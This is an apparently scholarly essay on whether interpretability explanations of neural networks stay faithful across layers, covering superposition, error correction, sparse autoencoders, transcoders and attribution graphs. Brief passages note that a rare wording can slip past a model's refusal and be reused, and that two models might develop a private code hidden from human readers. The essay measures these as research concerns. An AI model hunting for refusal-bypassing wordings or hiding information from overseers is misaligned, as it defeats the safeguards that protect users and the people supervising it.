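The argument from depth has a strong mathematical reply. Measured in bits, the average errors of successive steps add up and never multiply, even in a chaotic system.

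The reply uses the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole sequence of events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

*P*(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) = *P*(*x₁*) *P*(*x₂* | *x₁*) … *P*(*xₙ* | *x₁*, …, *xₙ₋₁*).

A causal model *Q* has its own version of each factor. The KL divergence is the average of log₂(*P*/*Q*), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the total divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each step:

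*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ average of *D*(*P*(*xᵢ* | earlier values) ‖ *Q*(*xᵢ* | earlier values)).

If each of 100 variables contributes 0.01 bits of divergence, the total is 1 bit. The divergence for the final variable alone can't exceed 1 bit, since ignoring the other variables never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The limit therefore applies even when the causal model runs from beginning to end without corrections.

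This differs from the air-conditioner example, where KL errors were not additive. The chain rule adds up one model's errors over variables, measured against the truth, whereas Rischel and Weichwald compared each model in a series with the next.

The reply can hold even in a system where an error grows from 0.01 to 11.6. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 1.1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A causal model does the same, but its result is 0.01 too high at every step. After fifty steps, its average forecast is 11.6 too high. By then the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 26, so the model predicts the final number poorly, as would any other model without access to the noise values. The error in the average forecast is less than half of that standard deviation, and the divergence is only 0.15 bits, below the chain rule's limit of 0.36 bits.

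One bit is still a large error. By Pinsker's inequality, it allows the model to be wrong by up to 59 percentage points about the probability of an event. Lowering that limit to six points would require each of the 100 variables to contribute at most 0.0001 bits.

A more basic problem is that the reply depends on how much noise there is. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.1, each step would contribute about 72 bits. With no noise, the divergence would be infinite. The step from one layer of a network to the next normally involves no randomness, so a causal model that predicts one exact value for each activation has an infinite divergence if it is even slightly wrong.

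The model can avoid this by predicting probabilities and treating the omitted details as noise. But such a model can have no error in bits and still be useless. Suppose the omitted details determine whether a network answers yes or no, and each answer occurs half the time. A model that always gives a 50% chance of yes matches the frequencies perfectly, even though someone with a full record of the activations could predict every answer.

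The chain rule also averages errors over the situations that the real system normally produces, so rare failures barely affect the total, as with the factory's fault light. Suppose a feature is active in one text in 1,000, and the network refuses to answer whenever it is active. A causal model gives refusal a probability of only 1/1,024 in those cases and is right about all the others. Its error is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, when the feature is active, but only 0.01 bits on average, which is no more than each variable contributed in the example above. The error is 10 bits every time if an experimenter activates the feature by hand, or if users start sending only texts that activate it.

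One could require each step to be accurate in every possible situation instead of on average. This would restore the limit on errors under interventions, as long as the interventions didn't change how the summaries relate to the details they omit. The France and Japan experiment may well change this, because the next layers receive Japan's summary along with details that normally accompany France.

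### Unknown details and recorded ones

Treating omitted details as noise is reasonable for a gas, because chaos prevents any observer from using them to improve a long-range forecast. The best available forecast is then a probabilistic one.

Anyone with access to a network's weights can find the omitted details. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, who work on a general theory of causal abstraction for interpretability, note that in an obvious sense people already know every low-level causal fact about a deep learning model. Similarly, an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of networks, calls a network's parameters a finite description of the network and compares them to a compiled computer program, which may be very large but which people can often come to understand.

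This weakens the argument that chaos leads observers to shared summaries. One observer of a network can know more details about it than another, and may correctly predict an answer that the other can only assign a probability to.

A network's details are also repeatable. Two samples of gas at the same temperature will never have the same arrangement of molecules, but a network produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, apart from small rounding differences between computers. (Many language models choose their words partly at random, but only after the network has calculated the probabilities.) Suppose a causal model gives a 99% chance that a network will refuse a dangerous request, because the network refuses 99 out of 100 versions of the request. If the exception depends on a detail that the causal model omits, the causal model represents it as chance, even though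 a user who finds the wording that works can reuse it.

Repeatability also lets researchers record the error term on an input where a causal model fails, look for the part that changed the answer and add it to the summary, as meteorologists add wind to temperature and pressure. If they need only the network's answer to one input, they can run the network instead of using a causal model.

The objection matters most for inputs that nobody has tried. A researcher can't record activations that haven't occurred, so she may have to settle for probabilities, much like someone forecasting the behaviour of a gas. But those probabilities depend on which inputs people will choose. If the omitted details are decisive for one wording in a million, a random sample of a few thousand will probably miss it, but someone searching for it may find it.

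## How trained networks keep noise under control

The fourth premise of the objection is that a computation does not shrink small errors along the way. There is good reason to doubt this, because many networks probably create a lot of internal noise, and a deep network could not work if that noise grew at every layer.

### Superposition and interference

The noise comes from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French, that has its own direction in activation space. In *D* dimensions, at most *D* directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so if a layer stores more than *D* features, some of their directions must overlap.

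Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, in directions 120° apart. A feature's reading is how far the activations extend in its direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1, but the other two readings are −0.5 (the cosine of 120°) instead of 0. These false readings are called interference. A network can remove them with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.5, and ReLU can't restore the lost half. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

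In general, if feature *i* has strength *xᵢ* and a direction *fᵢ* of length 1, the reading of feature *j* is

*xⱼ* + Σ *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* · *fⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. Two random directions in *D* dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√*D*, or 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. Ten other active features of strength 1 would then disturb a reading by about 0.1, and a hundred would disturb it by about 0.3.

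Researchers commonly assume that language models use superposition. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the evidence for this as indirect, mainly the success of sparse autoencoders at finding interpretable directions.

### Packing many circuits into one network

Storing features is much easier than computing with them. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* describes a way to compute with them by packing many small networks, or circuits, into a larger one. Suppose there are *T* circuits, each with *d* neurons per layer, and the large network has *D* neurons per layer. If *Td* exceeds *D*, the circuits have to share neurons. The design copies each neuron in a circuit to several neurons of the large network and reads its value by averaging the copies. If another circuit disturbs one copy, the average changes only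 a little. This works only if the number of circuits active on any one input, *z*, is small.

A reader calculated that noise would grow too much from layer to layer in the original design, and a revised version followed in 2025. The revision's error analysis follows the noise through two layers. In the first layer, an active circuit shares neurons with inactive circuits, so its signals give an inactive circuit a small value where there should be zero. On average, the square of this leak is *d*/*D* times the square of the signal. With *z* active circuits, the total for each inactive circuit is *zd*/*D*.

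In the next layer, this noise returns to the active circuits. The weights of all *T* circuits are permanently part of the large network, so an inactive circuit's weights act on whatever has leaked into it. Some of the result lands on neurons that an active circuit uses. Each inactive circuit returns a fraction *d*/*D* of what it received, and there are nearly *T* of them, so the mean squared error in an active circuit is about

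*T* × (*zd*/*D*) × (*d*/*D*) = *zTd*²/*D*².

Each later layer adds about the same amount of error. For the error to stay small, *T* must be well below *D*²/(*zd*²). The number of circuits can therefore grow with the square of the network's width, whereas the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially. A toy network with only one layer of computation has no returning noise, so experiments on such networks can make superposition look easier than it is.

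This calculation assumes that the network suppresses noise at every layer. Otherwise the typical error would grow by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*) per layer, which exceeds 1 whenever the circuits have to share neurons. The revised design suppresses noise with the flat part of ReLU. Each neuron has a negative offset, so a small leak leaves its total below zero and its output at exactly zero. Only the neurons that active circuits use let noise through.

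### A case with 557 circuits

The researchers tested the revised design on a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional arrow by a fixed angle at each layer if its on–off indicator is 1, and should output nothing if the indicator is 0. Together the circuits need 2,228 neurons per layer, but the network has only 1,000, so without suppression the typical error would grow by a factor of about 1.5 per layer.

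The design divides the 1,000 neurons into four groups of 250, one for each of a circuit's four neurons, and places six copies of each circuit neuron in its group. Each of the 1,000 neurons is used by about 13 circuits, and each circuit shares neurons with about 74 others. Two circuits share at most one neuron in a group, so an active circuit can disturb only one of the six copies of another circuit's neuron, and the leak is 1/6, or about 0.17.

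The indicators show how a nonlinearity removes such leaks. At each layer, the network replaces an indicator *α* with

ReLU(2*α* − 0.5) − ReLU(2*α* − 1.5).

This is 0 if *α* is below 0.25 and 1 if it is above 0.75. A leak of 0.17 becomes 0, and an active indicator that has slipped to 0.9 returns to 1. A single ReLU would not be enough. For example, ReLU(2*α* − 1) also turns small leaks into 0, but it doubles the error in an active indicator each time it is applied, so 0.99 becomes 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92.

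This protection can fail when two active circuits share neurons with the same inactive circuit. The inactive circuit's indicator can then read 2/6, or 0.33, which is above the threshold, and the next layer receives 0.17 instead of 0. Given the overlaps above, we would expect two randomly chosen active circuits to cause this error in about ten inactive ones.

The test results got worse with depth and with the number of active circuits. An error of 1 in the position of the arrow's tip is no better than guessing the average. With one active circuit, the average circuit stayed below that error for the first four of five rotations, and all 557 circuits stayed below it for the first two. With two active circuits, all 557 stayed below it for only the first rotation. With three, at least one circuit did not stay below it even for the first rotation.

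The errors also grew faster than the formula predicts. Once the noise was large enough to cross the thresholds, it switched on neurons that should have been off, and these let in more noise. The researchers call this a "seizure". In the same network, small errors disappear but large ones grow, so whether the fourth premise holds depends on the size of the error.

In practice, the design works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below about 0.004. For circuits of four neurons, a layer of 1,000 neurons can then hold only 250 circuits, as many as would fit if no circuits shared neurons. If the same limit holds for wider layers, a layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing.

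### Whether training produces such designs

People designed these circuits by hand, and training might not produce anything similar. The first apparent example was misleading. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) traced the network's advantage to an accident of the set-up, which mixed other inputs into its target outputs. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest.

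A different training objective gave a better result. Training usually penalises the square of each error, so an error of 1 on one output counts as much as errors of 0.1 on a hundred outputs. With a fourth-power penalty, the single large error counts a hundred times more than the small ones combined, which discourages a network from ignoring half its task. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a network trained this way spread each function over its own small set of neurons, much as the theoretical designs do. It is still an open question in toy models whether deeper networks also learn to correct errors between layers.

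### Rounding the weights

The evidence from large language models is less direct, but these are the networks that people most want to explain. Engineers routinely compress them by rounding their weights, which suggests that they tolerate small errors. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits cuts the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16, yet careful rounding to 4 bits usually reduces a large model's measured performance only slightly.

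Averaging alone does not explain this. Suppose rounding weights to values 0.1 apart changes them by about 0.03 on average, and typical weights are about 0.3. If a neuron adds up 1,000 products with random signs, the rounding errors partly cancel, but so do the products, so the error is still about 10% of the total. Either many of the terms must reinforce each other, or later steps must tolerate the error.

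Engineers also help the errors cancel. Many compression methods choose how to round each weight by checking the effect on sample inputs. Plain rounding to two or three bits can ruin a model that a more careful method would preserve. The success of compression therefore shows that networks tolerate some well-chosen errors, but not that they tolerate every error of the same size.

### Small changes to activations

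Experimenters can also disturb the activations directly. In 2024 Stefan Heimersheim rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, towards random directions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves an activation vector by about two-thirds of its length. When he started from artificial activations with realistic averages and correlations, the predictions began to change immediately. He suggested that the initial stability, called an activation plateau, came from error correction, but warned that there might be a trivial explanation.

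In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activations in small steps from those produced by one text to those produced by another. When the first text was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second replaced "very" with "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. In networks with random weights, the output changed almost steadily. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. Errors shrink inside the stable regions, where the output hardly changes, but an error near a boundary can grow suddenly.

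In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim located the source of the effect in GPT-2 Large. They found that plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each successive layer. The plateaus hardly changed when they fixed the output of the attention blocks, which move information between words, but disappeared when they fixed the output of the blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each word separately. This agrees with the theory that nonlinearities remove the noise.

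A network that corrects interference has to remove noise without removing real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for this in six language models from different families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They found candidate feature directions by comparing pairs of texts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then measured how far they could push activations in each direction, and in mixtures of two directions, before the output changed by a set amount.

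Suppose a push of size 1 in either direction alone is just enough. They modelled a mixed push, with components *a* and *b*, as just enough when

|*a*|*ᵖ* + |*b*|*ᵖ* = 1.

If *p* is 2, only the total size of the push matters. If *p* is larger, a mixture has to be larger than a pure push to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a median *p* of 2.30 for the candidate features and about 2.0 for random directions. The difference is consistent across models but small, since an even mixture of two features needs to be only about 5% larger. If the same formula held for 1,000 features, an even mixture would need to be 57% larger. Interference spread over many features would therefore do less harm than an equally large error concentrated on one.

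The true protection may be stronger. In a toy network whose features the researchers knew, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions moderately misaligned with those features. The candidate features in the language models may likewise be misaligned with the real ones. The researchers also allow that plateaus may reflect some other kind of learned robustness, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the region that ordinary text produces.

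### Missing components and damaged inputs

Some networks compensate for much larger disturbances. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after one attention layer's contribution to a language model was removed, another layer often made up for part of it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

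Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how later parts of a network compensate for changes to a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3. They found this repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, from almost none to enough to raise the score above its original value.

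Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the activations to a standard size before the final scores. Removing a useful head usually makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything that is left. Suppose the correct word's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the rescaling magnifies that by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. This repair is a side effect of the rescaling and doesn't replace what the head computed.

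More recently, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input instead. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, they trained small networks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only undamaged examples. A ten-layer network still gave the right answer half the time when they corrupted 40% of the numbers. Further training on moderately damaged sequences raised that level to 90%. These results suggest that ordinary training provides some tolerance, and that practice with a particular kind of error can add a lot more.

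Garg and Beck studied pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, comparing the actual effect of a damaged input with a straight-line forecast from the effect of a very small change. By the final layer, the forecast's error was six to eight times larger when the model failed than when it recovered, so a network's response to tiny errors is a poor guide to its failures, which are the cases that matter most. They also cite an earlier result that deleting or swapping middle layers leaves 72–95% of a language model's predictions unchanged and alters the other 5–28%.

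### From a network's own noise to an explanation's errors

A network that learned its task amid its own interference should tolerate more interference of the same kind. A causal model could then leave out the interference and still predict the network well, because the network removes it. But the causal model would have to include the thresholds that the network uses to remove it. If the model treated every step as a weighted sum, nothing would stop its own small errors from passing from step to step.

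The errors in a human explanation may be larger than interference and point in different directions. In the earlier example of the traveller in Lyon, a causal model with no variable for the date leaves the whole date feature in its error term, as a full-strength signal in a direction that later layers use. Good error correction would preserve this signal, because it removes noise without removing features. A network's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence about how it will respond to an explanation's errors.

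Averages over ordinary inputs can also hide failures on unusual ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a mathematical study of computation in superposition, points out that a layer can have an average error rate below 10⁻²¹ per logic gate and still fail on most inputs, because one wrong gate is enough for a failure and a layer with enough gates will nearly always have one. The usual reliability results also assume that the choice of active features is independent of how the network stores them. In the network with 557 circuits, someone who knew the layout could break that assumption by activating six circuits that each share a different neuron with the same inactive circuit. The inactive circuit's indicator would then read 6/6, as if it were on, and no threshold could correct the error.

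## What is lost when a network is replaced by its explanation

Researchers can test how much an explanation's errors matter by replacing the activations at some point in the network with *â*, the part that the explanation accounts for, and running the remaining layers as usual. If the error term *e* is unimportant, the network's predictions will hardly change.

For a language model, the simplest comparison is how often its first choice for the next token stays the same. A more sensitive comparison uses the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.30 if *p* is always 10% and 3.00 if *p* is always 5%.

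Replacing the activations at one layer measures the damage from a single error, which the original layers after it may shrink or amplify. Replacing many layers at once is a harder test, because each later replacement receives activations that earlier ones have distorted and adds its own error. The objection from small details is about errors that accumulate this way, so single-layer results can't settle it.

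### Sparse autoencoders at a single layer

A sparse autoencoder writes a layer's activations as

*a* = *b* + Σ *fᵢvᵢ* + *e*,

where *vᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is its strength on this input, and *b* is a constant vector. The strengths are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any one input. Training penalises both the size of *e* and the use of many features. These aims conflict, because the autoencoder could usually shrink the error by using more features, but people would then find the result harder to read. In practice some error always remains.

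In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared an autoencoder's reconstruction errors with random errors in GPT-2 Small. He replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and then with a point at the same distance from the original in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random point did.

Later that year Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim argued that Gurnee's random errors were a poor baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others and a completely random direction mostly misses the ones the network uses. When they compared the autoencoder's errors with random changes that better resembled the natural variation in activations, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. This suggests that sparse autoencoders aren't peculiar, but their errors are still just as damaging.

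Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied what the errors contain in a 2024 paper. A linear map from the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones. Some of the error probably came from features that the dictionary had not learned but a larger one might. But the part that the linear map couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer such features, and it still raised the loss in proportion to its size. Enlarging the dictionary may therefore leave some of the error.

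### Why a small rise in loss can be a large loss of ability

Researchers often report an autoencoder's quality as the percentage of loss it "recovers", where 0% is the network's loss with the layer's activations set to zero and 100% is the intact network's loss. Lucius Bushnaq has argued that this makes reconstructions look far better than they are, because a network missing a whole layer is almost useless and easy to improve on. He prefers to ask how much less training would have produced a network with the same loss as the one using the reconstruction.

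In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to a loss of 2.71. One of their simplified versions of it has a loss of 3.02. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the simplified version keeps 96% of the original's improvement over even guessing. But the original had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training computation.

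The two figures differ so much because training has diminishing returns. A language model quickly learns common words and basic grammar, which sharply reduces the loss. It then learns rarer facts and subtler patterns, each of which helps with only a few tokens. Most of the training computation goes into these small improvements, so a reconstruction that omits them all may raise the loss by only a few tenths.

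Replacing the activations of even a single layer can greatly reduce a network's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This raised the loss to what GPT-4 would have had with 10% of its training computation.

This measure does not show which abilities disappeared. A damaged network and a partly trained one can have the same loss yet fail on different texts. The percentages for two networks are also comparable only if both were trained with about the same computational efficiency.

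In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a language model's computation that best approximates its full output. They found that a small subgraph, drawn mostly from the early layers, could reconstruct the most probable part of the output. This suggests that an explanation could often give the right next word while leaving out most of the computation, although the study did not test an interpretable replacement, because the subgraph consists of the network's own components.

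### Explanations in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders use text in place of a dictionary of features. One language model, the verbaliser, takes an activation vector and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, takes only the description and predicts the original vector. Both start as copies of the network under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. After some training on text summaries, the verbaliser is rewarded for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activations accurately.

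Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²),

where *ā* is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, reached between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.8, the typical error is √0.2, or 45%, as long as the typical distance from the average. At 0.6 it is 63% as long, so these error terms are far from small.

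The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, when the input was about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that it mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about specific details. The proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify individual false claims with any confidence.

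The two models could also develop a private code, which would let the reconstructor use information that a human reader couldn't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added a rescaled copy of the difference to the real activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the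 time, and some of the results were odd or partly incoherent.

Adding a difference is gentler than replacing the activations, because it leaves the original error term in place. If *â* and *â′* are the reconstructions before and after the edit, adding *â′* − *â* to the real activations gives

*a* + (*â′* − *â*) = *â′* + *e*.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead replaced the activations at that point with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan for the rhyme may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not capture it accurately enough. The same replacement did change the rhyme in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

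The descriptions can be useful despite these errors. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before it replied. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They could find the cause without a precise reconstruction, but the autoencoder covers only one layer, so this success is little evidence of how errors would behave if an explanation replaced the network's whole computation.

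### Keeping the errors in the circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders throughout a network and kept the autoencoders' errors as part of the explanation. In a typical language model, the attention blocks and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Marks and colleagues used separate autoencoders for the block outputs and the residual stream, then drew the whole computation as a graph with a node for every feature and every error term. Since the features and errors add up to the original activations, the complete graph gives exactly the same answers as the network.

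To find the nodes that matter for a task, they compared pairs of sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let *m* be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in *m* when the node takes the value it has for the other sentence and everything before it stays the same. Measuring this for every node would take too long, so they estimated it by multiplying the change in the node's value by the slope of *m*. This worked well except in the earliest layers, where the estimates were too low. Averaging the slope at ten points between the node's two values improved the estimates there.

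They kept the nodes with the largest effects as a circuit *C*, and tested it by fixing all the other nodes at their average values. Its faithfulness is

[*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)],

where *M* is the full network and ∅ is the network with every node fixed at its average. If *m* is 4 for the full network, 0 with everything averaged and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75.

On subject–verb agreement, feature circuits with about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and circuits with about 500 did so for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. However, comparing node counts favours the feature circuits, because a single error node can contain hundreds of unexplained numbers, whereas a neuron is one number.

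Marks and colleagues therefore also removed the error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely reduced performance, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only those for the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. This is probably because almost all information passes through the residual stream, so details lost there are unavailable to later layers, while an error in one block's output affects only what that block adds.

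The features were still essential. Removing only a few of the most important ones eliminated the network's ability to do the task, even with every error term left in place. The task required both the features and the error terms.

A circuit with hundreds of nodes is also hard for people to follow. For their detailed study of sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues chose circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. The features in these circuits have sensible roles. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others carry that information past the end of the clause, and others promote the matching verb. But each circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, and even this score excludes the first third of the circuit, which tends to respond to specific words that differ between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

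### Replacing the computation in every layer

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations but do not explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A transcoder does more of this, because it predicts a block's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of the MLP block at layer *ℓ* is

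*ŷ_ℓ* = Σ *W*_(*k*→*ℓ*) *f_k*,

where the sum runs over layers *k* up to *ℓ*, *f_k* lists the strengths of the features at layer *k*, and *W*_(*k*→*ℓ*) contains their contributions to layer *ℓ*.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

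The researchers then built a replacement model by swapping all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model for the transcoder's features. They tested it on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The two models' top predictions matched 50% of the time. Agreement was higher than with separate transcoders for each layer, and it rose with larger dictionaries. It also depended on the original model's attention blocks, which the replacement model kept.

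Small errors at each layer could produce a result like this. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP blocks, and if each replacement independently preserved the answer 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷). But the errors are not independent, because each replacement receives activations that the earlier ones have altered, and the transcoder was trained only on activations from the original network. Ameisen and colleagues report that reconstruction errors can compound across layers as a result.

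### Exact agreement on one prompt

To study a network's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model that gives exactly the same output as the network. They run the network on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also keep the network's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the scaling factors that keep activations to a standard size.

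Adding an error term can make an explanation's output match the network's, but that match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Suppose a machine squares its input, and someone explains it as multiplying by 2.5. For an input of 3, the machine gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.5. Adding an error term of 1.5 makes them agree. But if the input changes to 4, the machine gives 16, and the explanation with the same error term gives 11.5.

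The researchers draw the local model's computation as an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each feature contributes to other features and to the answer. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the explanation does not account for them. Two scores describe how much the graph depends on these nodes. The completeness score measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from sources other than errors. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error node.

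For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains of features, and an error node can enter at each extra link. If 80% of the input at each step is explained, 64% of the influence is explained after two steps and 41% after four.

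Cutting a graph down to a readable size loses more. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

### How disagreement grows between layers

A better test of the local model is to make the same change in both it and the original network, then compare the effects in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues did this with changes to features and with random changes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared difference between them was about 40% of the squared size of the effect.

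The disagreement grew considerably over the following layers. The effects diverged gradually in direction, but their sizes could differ wildly. The researchers suspect this happens because the local model keeps the scaling factors from the original run, whereas the real network recalculates them after every change. If so, the explanation lacks one of the mechanisms that limit disturbances in the network.

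Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately, but they matched the direction of the effects slightly less faithfully in some tests and made larger errors in their size. A smaller error at each layer therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller error at the end, since the explanation may also amplify errors differently from the network. This is fairly direct evidence of the compounding expected under the objection, although it comes mainly from one 18-layer model with its attention patterns held fixed.

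Broader predictions often succeeded anyway. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing France with Japan in the currency example is the same kind of experiment.

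In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs, one at a time. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect on the second feature of switching off the first. So the graphs showed fairly well which features affected which others, but could not reliably predict the size of an effect many layers later.

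The successful experiments were somewhat easy tests to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried intervening up to different layers, and used the layer that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features far outside their usual range to change an answer. Their method also made it almost certain that a feature's direct effect on the next feature in the graph would match the prediction, so only the later, indirect effects really tested the graph.

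### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the one-quarter figure is a judgement about usefulness rather than a measurement, it can't be compared directly with the 50% agreement of the uncorrected replacement model.

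Error nodes sometimes hid the most important part of a computation. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had caused the refusal. The spelling was unlike most of the text used to train the transcoder, which probably made the reconstruction worse. People investigating a model's safety often most want to understand strange inputs like this.

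Other failures came from the attention patterns, which the method uses but does not explain. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. An explanation can therefore omit the crucial step without a large reconstruction error, because the original network has already performed that step.

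More is lost when people describe features in words. Swapping in the transcoder tests the features' exact numerical behaviour but not these descriptions, so the replacement model would work equally well if they were wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. Most features can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of cases to test.

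### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 weight matrices, apart from those that convert tokens to activations and back, as

*W* = Σ *u_c v_c*ᵀ + Δ.

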